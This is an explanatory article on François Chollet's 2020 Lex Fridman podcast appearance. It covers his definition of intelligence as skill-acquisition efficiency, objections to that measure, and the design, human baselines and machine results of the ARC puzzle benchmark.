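# François Chollet on measuring intelligence and the ARC test: Lex Fridman Podcast episode 120 (2020)

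## The August 2020 conversation and its background

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular open-source library for building neural networks. In August 2020, while he worked at Google, he talked with the interviewer Lex Fridman for two and a half hours about what intelligence is and how to measure it in machines. In brief, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has.

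The conversation is episode 120 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. One of the podcast's feeds dates it to 30 August 2020 and another to 31 August, presumably because of time zones. Both list its length as 2 hours, 34 minutes and 47 seconds, which includes about five minutes of introduction and advertisements. Fridman, who had run a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at MIT, was interviewing Chollet for the second time.

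Much of the talk concerns Chollet's November 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He told Fridman that people were looking at recent progress in machine learning and concluding that the field was about to solve general intelligence. He thought that judging such a claim required a precise definition of intelligence and a way to measure it. The paper offers both, along with a first attempt at a test, a set of grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). GPT-3, a three-month-old language model from OpenAI, was also topical, and public excitement about it had only recently taken off.

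Chollet and Fridman begin with two authors Chollet read as a teenager. Jean Piaget wrote about how children develop intelligence in stages, and Jeff Hawkins described the brain as a hierarchy of prediction modules. They then discuss language, mind maps, the definition of intelligence, GPT-3, the semantic web and self-driving cars. In the middle of the conversation, they spend about fifty minutes on tests for people and machines, ending with ARC. Afterward they discuss degrees of generalization, the Turing test, the Hutter Prize (a contest in compressing Wikipedia text) and the meaning of life.

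In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI that repeatedly improves AI would set off runaway growth in capability. He made the case again in his first appearance on the podcast, episode 38, released on 14 September 2019. Episode 120 has no extended argument on the subject and returns only to some of his premises, chiefly that a mind's environment and problems limit its intelligence, and that people do much of their thinking through culture and tools outside the brain.

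Chollet criticizes deep learning, but he also helped spread it by creating Keras, as he recounted in episode 38. He began work on it early in 2015, when by his estimate fewer than 10,000 people were working on deep learning. He had become interested in networks that process sequences such as text, found no reusable open-source version, and wrote one. Keras users described their networks in ordinary Python code, while most of the big libraries required static configuration files. Chollet then joined Google to do research on computer vision, adapted Keras to run on Google's new TensorFlow software in December 2015, and about a year later started building it into TensorFlow. In the same episode, Fridman found it a little funny that someone who dreamed of machines that reason had spent years making deep learning easy for everybody else.

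### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights, also called parameters, start out random. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. The examples are called training data, and the method is called deep learning when the network has many layers.

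The method works only if small changes in the network's weights produce small changes in its output. Otherwise, there is no direction in which to shift the weights. A word or picture must therefore first become a list of numbers, which represents a point in a space where some points are nearer to each other than others. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet contrasted this space with a subway map, on which distance does not matter, only whether a train runs from one station to another. He suspects that thoughts fit a map of connections better than a space of distances.

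Chollet gave an example from his own work of how the quality of training data matters. At Google he once worked on a network that classified images, trained on about 350 million labeled pictures. The labels came automatically from social media tags and from keywords on the web pages where the pictures appeared, and many were wrong. Adding more of this data improved the network a little, with quickly diminishing returns. A smaller set labeled by human annotators produced a better network in less training time.

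A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. This training needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answer. A user types an opening passage, called the prompt, and the model continues it one piece at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on text from across the web. Models like it are now called large language models, or LLMs. People were struck that GPT-3 seemed to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Chollet found this interesting but not yet proven.

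### Two views of the mind

Chollet thinks that AI researchers have worked from two views of the human mind, mostly without saying so, and that each view has shaped what they built and how they tested it.

In one view, the mind is a collection of fixed, special-purpose programs written by evolution. The idea goes back to Darwin, and evolutionary psychologists gave it its modern form in the 1960s and 1970s. Chollet's main example among AI researchers is Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who in 1968 defined AI as getting machines to do tasks for which a human would need intelligence. Under that definition, the researcher's job is to write down the rules people follow, store what people know in a database, and check the program's performance task by task. Learning played little part in this approach. Researchers regarded it as memorization, and until the 1980s many AI textbooks did not mention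 it.

The rival view is that the mind is a blank slate, which starts with next to nothing and acquires knowledge and skill from experience. In the paper, Chollet traces this view from Aristotle through Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared a child's brain to a new notebook with little mechanism and many empty sheets. The view was out of favor in the AI of the 1970s and came back with machine learning. Chollet told Fridman that many researchers now imagine a newborn's mind as a neural network with random weights that has not yet been trained. He thinks both generations made the same mistake of assuming the mind works like the technology they used, which was mainframe computers for Minsky's contemporaries and is neural networks for their successors.

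Fridman objected that he had met hardly anyone who had thought hard about intelligence and still believed that a neural network would be able to reason. Chollet partly agreed, saying that people who study intelligence seriously would not call the mind just a neural network. But he said the view was still popular in the deep learning community, more from intellectual laziness than from conviction. He added that some people did argue outright that existing methods would reach general intelligence with enough scale and data, and that some of the reaction to GPT-3 resembled this argument.

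Chollet describes the two pictures in the episode but rejects them only in the paper, where he calls both "likely incorrect". He argues against the fixed programs by pointing out that people acquire most of their skills during their lifetimes, and that many of these skills, such as playing the piano or doing linear algebra, have nothing to do with the problems their ancestors faced. He also argues against the blank slate, because people are born with priors, meaning knowledge relevant to a task that a learner has before starting to learn it. A baby, for example, does not have to discover from nothing that the world contains objects. Chollet says these priors make fast learning possible.

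The No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result, partly supports this. It holds that any two optimization methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Assuming that a pattern will continue works in some imaginable worlds and fails in just as many others. A method can therefore beat chance only if its assumptions suit the problems it is used on. But the theorem proves less than Chollet needs. It gives all conceivable problems equal weight, and he himself notes that the problems of our universe are not distributed that way. It shows that a learner needs some assumptions, but not how many or whether they must be inborn. Chollet relies on developmental psychology for the claim that humans have particular inborn assumptions.

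Real neural networks are not quite blank either. When Fridman suggested that programs which learn the board game Go by playing against themselves start from very few priors, Chollet replied that the type of network they use has assumptions about two-dimensional space built into its design. The blank slate therefore describes how some researchers talk about networks better than it describes the networks themselves. The paper also allows for many positions in between. Chollet mainly uses the contrast to ask how much of any impressive system's ability its makers built in, how much came from data, and how well the system copes with situations that neither prepared it for.

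### What Chollet takes from psychometrics

The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a similar distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. Working out the rule behind a strange pattern of shapes takes fluid intelligence, while reading and writing rely on crystallized intelligence. Chollet wants AI researchers to measure something like the fluid kind, and thinks they have nearly always measured the crystallized kind.

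Cattell's distinction belongs to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and personality traits. The field began early in the twentieth century, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a test to tell children with mental disabilities from children with behavior problems. At about the same time, Charles Spearman noticed that scores on quite different tests were correlated. As an example, Chollet says that pupils who do well in mathematics unsurprisingly tend to do well in physics, but they also tend to write better English essays. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains all such correlations.

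In its simplest form the idea fits in one line. Suppose each person's score on a test is the sum of two parts,

score = *a* × *g* + a part specific to that test,

where the number *a*, between 0 and 1, says how strongly the test depends on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and all quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *a* values. With 0.8 for a mathematics test and 0.6 for an essay (invented figures), the predicted correlation is 0.48. Statisticians work in the opposite direction: they start from the observed correlations and look for the hidden quantity that would best account for them.

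Nobody observes *g* directly in a person the way they observe height. Fridman admitted that it sounded like astrology to him when he first heard of it. Chollet answered that *g* is real as a pattern in the scores of large numbers of people, and that he wants to use it in that sense. He said he would not learn much about a person from their IQ, but he can learn something about how human abilities are organized from the test results of a large population. He cannot learn from those results why abilities are organized that way, since a correlation is compatible with many different mechanisms in the brain.

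The most widely accepted account of that organization is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists who contributed to it. It has three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including fluid intelligence, that each cover a wide family of related tasks. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, which are close to skill at one particular task. Other theories divide the middle differently, and one has four levels, but they also put a general factor at the top.

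Chollet takes from psychological testing the principle that a test should use many tasks the test-taker has not seen before. He also adopts the field's standards that a test should give reproducible results, measure what it claims to measure, run under the same conditions for everyone and not favor one group for irrelevant reasons. He leaves out crystallized abilities and does not want the psychologists' list of human abilities to serve as a blueprint for machines. He also does not think one can simply give a computer an IQ test. Test designers assume that people have not practiced for the test, but a developer can study the tasks beforehand and program a computer to solve them. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans did this with geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests, writing the method of solution into a program called ANALOGY.

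Chollet argues that the general factor does not make human intelligence general without limit, and he compares it to physical fitness. If scientists tested many people at sprinting, soccer, swimming and table tennis, the results would be correlated, because people who are good at soccer are often good at sprinting too. Certain bodily traits, such as lung volume, would also correlate with certain results. The scientists would find a physical *g* that matched what people already mean by being fit. But nobody can fly, as Fridman pointed out, and even the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus, at the bottom of the ocean or in most of the rest of the universe.

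At the same time, the human body can do far more than it evolved for. It evolved roughly for running after prey on the savanna, yet people use it to climb mountains and swim across lakes. Chollet attributes this to an ancestral environment so changeable that adaptability itself became an advantage. He thinks the mind evolved the same way, so people can write novels and plan trips to Mars but are still hopeless at whole classes of problems.

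The paper gives some evidence for the mental half of the comparison. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, a problem that is hard for computers in its general form. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule of always going next to the farthest point. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four. One would expect these results from a mind that evolved to navigate on the ground.

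In the paper, Chollet grants that people can use paper, computers and each other to solve problems that no unaided brain could, but he calls the gain in generality incremental. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he sounded more generous, saying that civilization has capabilities far beyond those of any individual brain. The two positions are consistent only if something can become far more capable without becoming far more general. His practical conclusion is less open to dispute. If human intelligence is broad but specialized, AI researchers have no universal intelligence to copy and have to say which range of tasks they care about. Chollet chooses the range that humans can handle. In this he differs from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had proposed ranking every possible agent on one absolute scale.

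### After the episode

Chollet left Google in 2024 after nine years to start his own AI company, according to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. His website lists him as co-founder of the company Ndea and of the ARC Prize, which runs competitions on his puzzles. Afifi-Sabet (2026) still introduced him as co-founder of the ARC Prize in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

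## Intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet defined intelligence as "the efficiency with which you acquire new skills" at tasks you did not know about and did not prepare for. His 2019 paper defines it more carefully as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a chosen range of tasks. The measure takes into account the system's priors, its experience (the relevant new information it receives while learning a task) and the tasks' generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far the test differs from the practice. Under this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practice for a similar time on tasks new to both, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

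### Process and product

Chollet distinguishes intelligence, a process, from skill, the output of that process. If a clever programmer studies chess and writes a fixed program that plays it well, writing the program takes intelligence, but the program is only the result. It can't play Go until a person rewrites it. Chollet compared calling such a program intelligent to confusing a road with a road-building company, which can build a route between any two places.

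People easily confuse skill with intelligence because skill in a human is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it in a limited time and could presumably have learned something else instead. A computer, however, may start out with knowledge of the game built in. Chollet uses this difference to explain why people keep changing their minds about what counts as AI. Each time a machine masters a task, critics object that it is not really thinking, and AI researchers complain that the critics have changed the criteria. Chollet's view is that the researchers who built the machine did the thinking.

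Fridman suggested that if the program's intelligence really belongs to the programmer, the programmer's may belong to the universe or to God. Chollet replied that this would take nothing away from humans, who show their own intelligence by handling tasks quite unlike anything their ancestors met. A machine with a maker can therefore count as intelligent, but only if it copes with things its maker did not prepare it for.

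### How developers buy skill

Chollet says that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task by writing rules into the system or training it on more data. A developer can generate endless games of Go to train a program, while a human player has limited time and energy. The paper's extreme case is a simple lookup table that stores an action for every situation in its training data and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored.

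Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It had trained on 45,000 years of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet grants that none of this matters to someone who only wants a machine that plays one game.

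### The formula

The paper turns the definition into a formula. In outline,

intelligence = average over tasks of: value × expected [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

In the formula, a system first trains on a task and produces a skill program, a fixed procedure for that task. The test then involves only this program. With a neural network, for example, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. Skill is the test score the program must reach to count as having solved the task. Value is how much the person measuring cares about that task.

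The other quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros contain little information, because a one-line program can print them. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the list of results. The theory can also measure the shortest program that produces an object when given a second object as input, without counting the second object's length. If the second object already contains most of the information needed, the program can be short.

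Let *S* be the shortest skill program that solves the task. The three remaining terms are then:

- Priors are the share of *S* that the system already contains before training. They range from 0 to 1, and irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- Experience is the information about *S* that the system could gain from the data at each training step, added up over all steps and divided by the length of *S*.
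- Generalization difficulty is the share of *S* still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that performed perfectly in training. (The paper's wording describes the share these two explain, but its formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Chollet illustrated generalization difficulty with a university exam in quantum physics. The exam is easy if its questions resemble the mock exams and hard if students have to improvise. But a question that is new to the students may be routine for a physicist, so difficulty depends on what the test-taker already knows.

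Here is an example with invented numbers, for a single task with value and skill both set to 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| System built with the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner's score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6. The slow learner reaches the same skill but needs more than twice the experience, so it gets 0.6 ÷ 2, or 0.3. Its experience can exceed 1 because information it failed to absorb counts again when it reappears. The last system performs the task perfectly but scores 0 because it had nothing left to learn.

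"Expected" in the formula means an average over the courses of training a system might go through, with failures counting as zero. If the fast learner reached the required skill in only half of them, its score would drop to 0.3. The formula leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk, so a system that learned from three examples would get the same score however much electricity it used. Chollet says researchers could add these factors, but he considered the efficient use of information the most useful thing to measure at the time.

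In practice, nobody can fully quantify a system's prior knowledge, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needed less experience to reach that level.

### Levels of generalization

Generalization means handling situations that differ from those already encountered, and Chollet distinguishes several degrees of it. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation does not generalize at all, because its search covers every situation that can arise in the game.

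The lowest real degree of generalization is robustness. A robust system can handle new cases of a familiar kind. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs can classify photographs it has not seen. Its developers know in advance how the new cases may vary. Chollet says machine learning has dealt with this kind of generalization since the 1950s.

Flexibility means coping with situations that the developers could not foresee, within one broad field. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization extends this to an open-ended range of fields. A robot designed for cooking would show it if, once sold, it could teach itself gardening in a couple of weeks. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, were capable of this. He told Fridman that humans are probably nowhere near the upper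 limit of intelligence, if there is one.

At any of these degrees, a situation can be new to the system alone or to its developers as well. Machine learning researchers usually ask whether it is new to the system, but Chollet wants tests of developer-aware generalization, in which it is new to both. Otherwise a program like ANALOGY would count as a good generalizer because the questions were new to it, even though Evans had written the method for solving them into the program.

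### Self-driving cars

Chollet and Fridman applied the definition to driving. On the scale engineers use to grade automated driving, a level 4 car drives itself without human help in certain areas or conditions, and a car at level 5, the highest level, would do so anywhere a person could. Fridman considered driving one of the most interesting tests of intelligence in use. Chollet did not think it was much of a test, because in his view skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills.

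Chollet said that with infinite training data, one could train a network to drive without any real intelligence, but that it is hard to collect enough data on rare situations. He recalled a Google paper in which about 30 million road situations were not enough to train a driving model, whereas a person needs 20 or 30 hours of practice. Fridman pointed out that people have watched others drive for years before their first lesson. Chollet answered that even an average driver who learned in Silicon Valley can rent a car in Tokyo and manage right away, although traffic keeps to the other side, the signs are different and the roads are narrower.

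Chollet would test a level 5 car's intelligence by having it learn to fly a commercial airplane and measuring how much training data and human help it needed. Fridman thought this was a big leap. He objected that driving already tests adaptation, since new situations keep arising on the road, perhaps once a month, and a level 5 car would have to handle them. Chollet agreed that driving has a very long tail of rare situations, but he thought a huge amount of data could cover it. He said that a system that needs examples of most possible situations before it can perform a task is mostly a lookup table.

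This seems to conflict with his own levels of generalization, in which a level 5 car is a standard example of flexibility. The two claims are compatible only if it matters how the car acquired its skill. A car whose makers had covered nearly every situation in advance would be merely robust, while one that managed with far less data would be flexible, though a passenger could not tell them apart. Under Chollet's definition, then, judging a car's intelligence requires knowing how it was trained as well as how it drives.

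Fridman also asked whether a learning-based system like Tesla's could reach level 4. Chollet said that level 4 was probably achievable and level 5 probably not, although he thought simulated data might eventually make up much of the shortfall. He preferred to use deep learning for perception and have engineers write an explicit model of the car's surroundings. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Its service supports the forecast that level 4 was within reach, but it does not test his doubts about level 5 because the cars operate only within set areas. Waymo's early service also relied on detailed maps as well as learned components, which is closer to the design Chollet recommended than to the one Fridman had asked about.

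### Cognition and compression

Near the end of the conversation, Fridman brought up the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress Wikipedia text. The prize is based on the idea that compression and intelligence are the same thing. To compress a text well, a program has to predict what comes next, and to predict well, it has to find patterns in the text. Chollet called this a beautiful idea that he used to believe. He now thinks that the mind uses compression to keep its models simple, but that thinking is not itself compression.

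Chollet's main example is a ten-year-old child. The shortest program that would have made the best possible decisions throughout the child's life so far would leave out everything that had not yet proved useful. It would therefore make very poor decisions over the next 70 years. Children instead play, explore and pick up knowledge that seems useless, some of which they later need. Chollet made the same point about investing. Compressing the past 20 years of stock prices into the best trading strategy might produce the advice to buy Apple and, more recently, Tesla, but a sensible investor who does not know the future holds a balanced portfolio.

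The paper has a smaller example that one can check by hand. A program must label points on a line as true or false. The training points are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is greater than zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. One could just as easily choose a third point on which the short rule succeeds and the longer program fails, so the example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does.

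Chollet's argument is also stronger against compressing behavior than against compressing data. The program in his ten-year-old example discards whatever did not affect past decisions. The Hutter Prize requires lossless compression, so the original text must be exactly recoverable, including every fact that looks useless. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on a program for solving ARC puzzles, uses a similar principle, in which the best model of a puzzle minimizes the combined length of the model and the examples described with its help. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colors takes about 332 bits to write out cell by cell. A rule is worth including if it saves more bits than it takes to state, and the description must still include any detail the rule misses.

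Liao and Gu (2025) took compression further in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their program, CompressARC, was inspired by the Hutter Prize and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. For each puzzle, it starts with an untrained neural network of 76,000 parameters, tiny by modern standards, which turns random numbers into a full set of grids. Training then reduces the total information needed to specify the network's input and to correct its mistakes in the grids that the puzzle shows. Corrections to the missing answer grid are not counted, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from the other grids with the least added information.

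After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. A more conventional image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. In one puzzle, the solver has to color boxes according to their direction from the center. Liao and Gu examined what CompressARC had kept from this puzzle and found the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colors to directions, which is roughly how a person would state the rule.

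This is a real problem for Chollet's expectation, in his paper, that the simplest program that fits a puzzle's examples would not generalize well to the test. In *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a programmer suggested a possible reason for that expectation. With only three examples, a program that stores part of the output may be shorter than one that implements the true rule. Even so, CompressARC finds the right answer in a fair number of cases by searching for short descriptions.

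CompressARC does not refute Chollet's wider argument. An ARC puzzle follows the same rule throughout, so its examples are a good guide to the test, whereas childhood is a poor guide to old age. CompressARC also sees the test input before it starts compressing, while the ten-year-old's program is based only on the past. Liao and Gu also put a lot of knowledge into the network by hand. They designed it to treat rotated, reflected and recolored versions of a puzzle alike, and they used the ARC training puzzles to guide their design. In Chollet's terms, these are priors, and they account for some of the skill.

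### Objections to the definition

No one can calculate the formula, because priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on the shortest program that produces a given result, and there is no general method for finding that program. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that the values also depend on the choice of programming language, since changing the language can add a large constant to every program length and so distort the ratios. In his example, a task has a generalization difficulty of 1/100. If another language makes both program lengths longer by a million, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which raises the task's difficulty from almost zero to almost the maximum.

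Researchers could agree on a single language with little built-in knowledge, but the lengths would remain uncomputable. Gurevich thinks the mathematics is not important to Chollet's approach and can serve as inspiration. Chollet suggests that researchers work with a computable approximation, and says the framework's main value is a change of perspective. That seems a fair defense of the idea, but it means researchers cannot use the formula to rank two actual systems. Any ranking has to come from a test such as ARC, whose designer uses judgment to control priors and experience.

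The measure also depends on which tasks someone includes and how much value they assign to each, as the summary *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* notes. If one system learns languages quickly and another learns spatial puzzles quickly, which one is more intelligent depends on how much value each task is given. Chollet acknowledges this, so he settles on the range of tasks that humans can handle.

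Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the founder of the Hutter Prize, tried to avoid such a choice. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, defined intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected reward in that environment

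Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a *K* of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a *K* of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

This formula does not reduce an agent's score for prior knowledge or long practice, so in Chollet's terms it measures skill. It still rewards learning indirectly, because the range of environments is too wide for any developer to write in a good strategy for each, and an agent that learns slowly loses reward in the meantime. But it still faces the problem of choosing values, because favoring simple environments is also a choice. Legg and Hutter justify that choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Their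 formula is also uncomputable, since it too relies on shortest programs.

A more basic objection is that people use the word "intelligent" for skilled performance as well as for fast learning. Few would call an experienced judge less intelligent than a law student just because the student picks up new games faster. Gurevich accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. When he raised the question with the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

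Chollet anticipated the objection that he misdescribes ordinary usage. He writes in his paper that many definitions may be valid in different contexts, that his is not the "one true" definition, and that he is not seeking broad consensus. He wants a definition that helps researchers build more general systems. These qualifications answer the objection, but they also limit what a low score shows. A system could learn inefficiently by his measure and still be intelligent in a sense that many people would recognize, or skilled enough to transform an industry.

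Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used, even when everyone agrees on what the system did. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on psychometrics or on the efficiency of acquiring skills.

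## The ARC test: design, forecasts and results

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula, so comparing people with machines requires a test. Chollet designed ARC, a set of 1,000 small visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he forecast that by the time machines matched people on ARC, they would probably be close to human level in fluid intelligence. A machine roughly matched people in December 2024, but Chollet then interpreted the result much more modestly than his forecast had suggested.

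### The puzzles

Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of colored grids (3.3 on average). The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver works out the rule from these pairs and applies it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colors.

One of the simplest tasks uses grids of three rows and three columns, with one gray cell in each row. In the finished grid, each row is all red if its gray cell was on the left, all yellow if it was in the middle and all green if it was on the right. Most people would see this quickly, even though the task includes no instructions to look at rows or consider position.

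The solver chooses the height and width of the answer grid, fills it in, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Under the 2019 rules, the solver had three tries and learned only whether each was correct; later contests allowed two. Of the 1,000 tasks, 400 are for training, 400 form a public evaluation set, and Chollet kept 200 private. He told Fridman that the format was not very original, since it resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. He thought the main difference was that ARC explicitly lists what a solver needs to know beforehand.

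### Core knowledge

That list comes from the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose theory of core knowledge describes what people know at birth or are primed to learn very soon after. Chollet described four systems:

- **Objects.** People treat things that move together as one object, and expect objects to bump into and hide each other. In ARC, a solver has to see a patch of touching cells as a thing, even when another shape covers part of it.
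- **Agents.** People see some objects as having goals. If one dot follows another around a screen, they see a chase, and Chollet said that babies as young as three months recognize goals. Nothing moves in ARC, but it helps to read some tasks as the start and end of a purposeful action, such as a line finding its way around obstacles.
- **Geometry.** This includes distance, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside.
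- **Number.** People can count a few items and see which of two groups is larger. Quantities in ARC stay below about ten.

A test in English would favor people who know English and machines trained on English text, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains. Restricting the test to core knowledge is meant to give everyone the same start. Chollet conceded in 2019 that what humans know innately was still an open question, and that ARC might not capture it correctly. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several tasks need logical operations such as AND and OR, which are not on his list of core knowledge.

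Chollet made the tasks by hand. A program could have produced them faster, but anyone who reconstructed it could have solved them all. He found the work hard because he kept running out of new ideas, and he admitted that some tasks overlap. The private set is meant to keep developers from writing solutions into their software, as Evans did with ANALOGY.

### The 2020 contest

Chollet first opened ARC to competitors on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, largely to find out whether somebody clever could cheat the test. The contest drew 913 teams for $20,000 in prizes. He told Fridman that machine scores had started at zero and risen within two weeks, and that the best program now solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. He thought this proved there was no obvious shortcut, but added that entrants were exploiting some flaws by guessing what sorts of tasks the hidden set might contain.

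The 20% figure is correct. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, report that the winner, known as icecuber, used only brute-force program search. Such software tries combinations of handwritten grid operations until one reproduces the demonstrations. No deep learning entry scored above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks.

His remark about shortcuts has held up less well. When the organizers later pooled all the 2020 entries, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, always with some variety of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of the test is not a useful measure of progress toward general intelligence. The pooled figure overstates how well the method works, because it combines the guesses of hundreds of teams, but a single brute-force entry eventually reached 40%.

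### How well people do

On the podcast, Chollet put human performance at close to 100%, though he had little data at the time. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, and two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. He announced that he would work with psychologists at New York University (NYU) on proper human testing.

In *Fast and flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues at NYU tested people on a selection of 40 tasks, and participants solved 80% on average. In *H-ARC* (2024), another NYU study, LeGris, Vong and colleagues covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 people recruited online, most of whom received five tasks each. With three tries per task, participants solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the harder evaluation tasks. About a quarter of the evaluation group dropped out early, so the evaluation average could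 be from 55.9% to 68.9%. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each task.

"Human parity" on ARC can therefore mean roughly 64%, the average score of people recruited online, or nearly 100%, the score of two able and willing testers. Chollet had also hoped to learn whether people and machines find the same tasks hard. LeGris and colleagues compared their participants with a program built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The program failed 225 evaluation tasks that at least one person solved, and it solved only two that everyone who tried them failed.

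### The forecast about human parity

Chollet expected programs to take a while to match humans on ARC. In the 2019 paper, he argued that a program solving ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He noted in support that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their performance on other mental tasks. This support is weak because a correlation among people need not hold among machines, as he says about chess. He called his claims "highly speculative" and warned that they might be entirely wrong, especially if ARC turned out to have shortcuts.

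For four years the scores rose slowly, and then they rose very fast:

| Date | System | Score on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kaggle winner | 20% |
| Start of 2024 | Best contest entry | 33% |
| November 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |

The o3 scores come from a different set of 100 hidden tasks than the contest scores. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that it cost $200 per task in the cheaper setting and $20,000 in the expensive one. They count the higher score as the first above the nominal human baseline. A version that OpenAI later released publicly scored 53% at a medium setting.

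In a January 2025 statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Chollet wrote that passing ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals rather little about how close a system is to human intelligence. This contradicts the forecast that parity on ARC would arrive together with nearly human fluid intelligence, because passing the test would then reveal a great deal about how close a system is.

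A critic could accuse Chollet of changing his standard once a machine had met it, which AI researchers have long complained that skeptics do. In early December 2024, Chollet and his co-organizers called ARC the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world and attributed the lack of progress on it to a lack of progress toward general intelligence. Within about a month, a machine had passed the test and Chollet was calling it very simple.

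Chollet may also have been correcting an estimate. He had told Fridman that ARC was a work in progress, and work on a harder version began in late 2021, three years before o3. He could also point out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. Its cost is a weaker objection, because his 2019 formula leaves out computing power. On the whole, his record fits doubts about the test from the start better than a change of rules after losing. But he later judged the forecast itself to be wrong, and he stated the correction clearly only after the result was in.

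### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

The original test has since been called ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but more demanding rules. A solver may have to apply several rules at once, or place a series of objects where each position depends on the one before. The designers tested 407 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them could solve. Participants correctly solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

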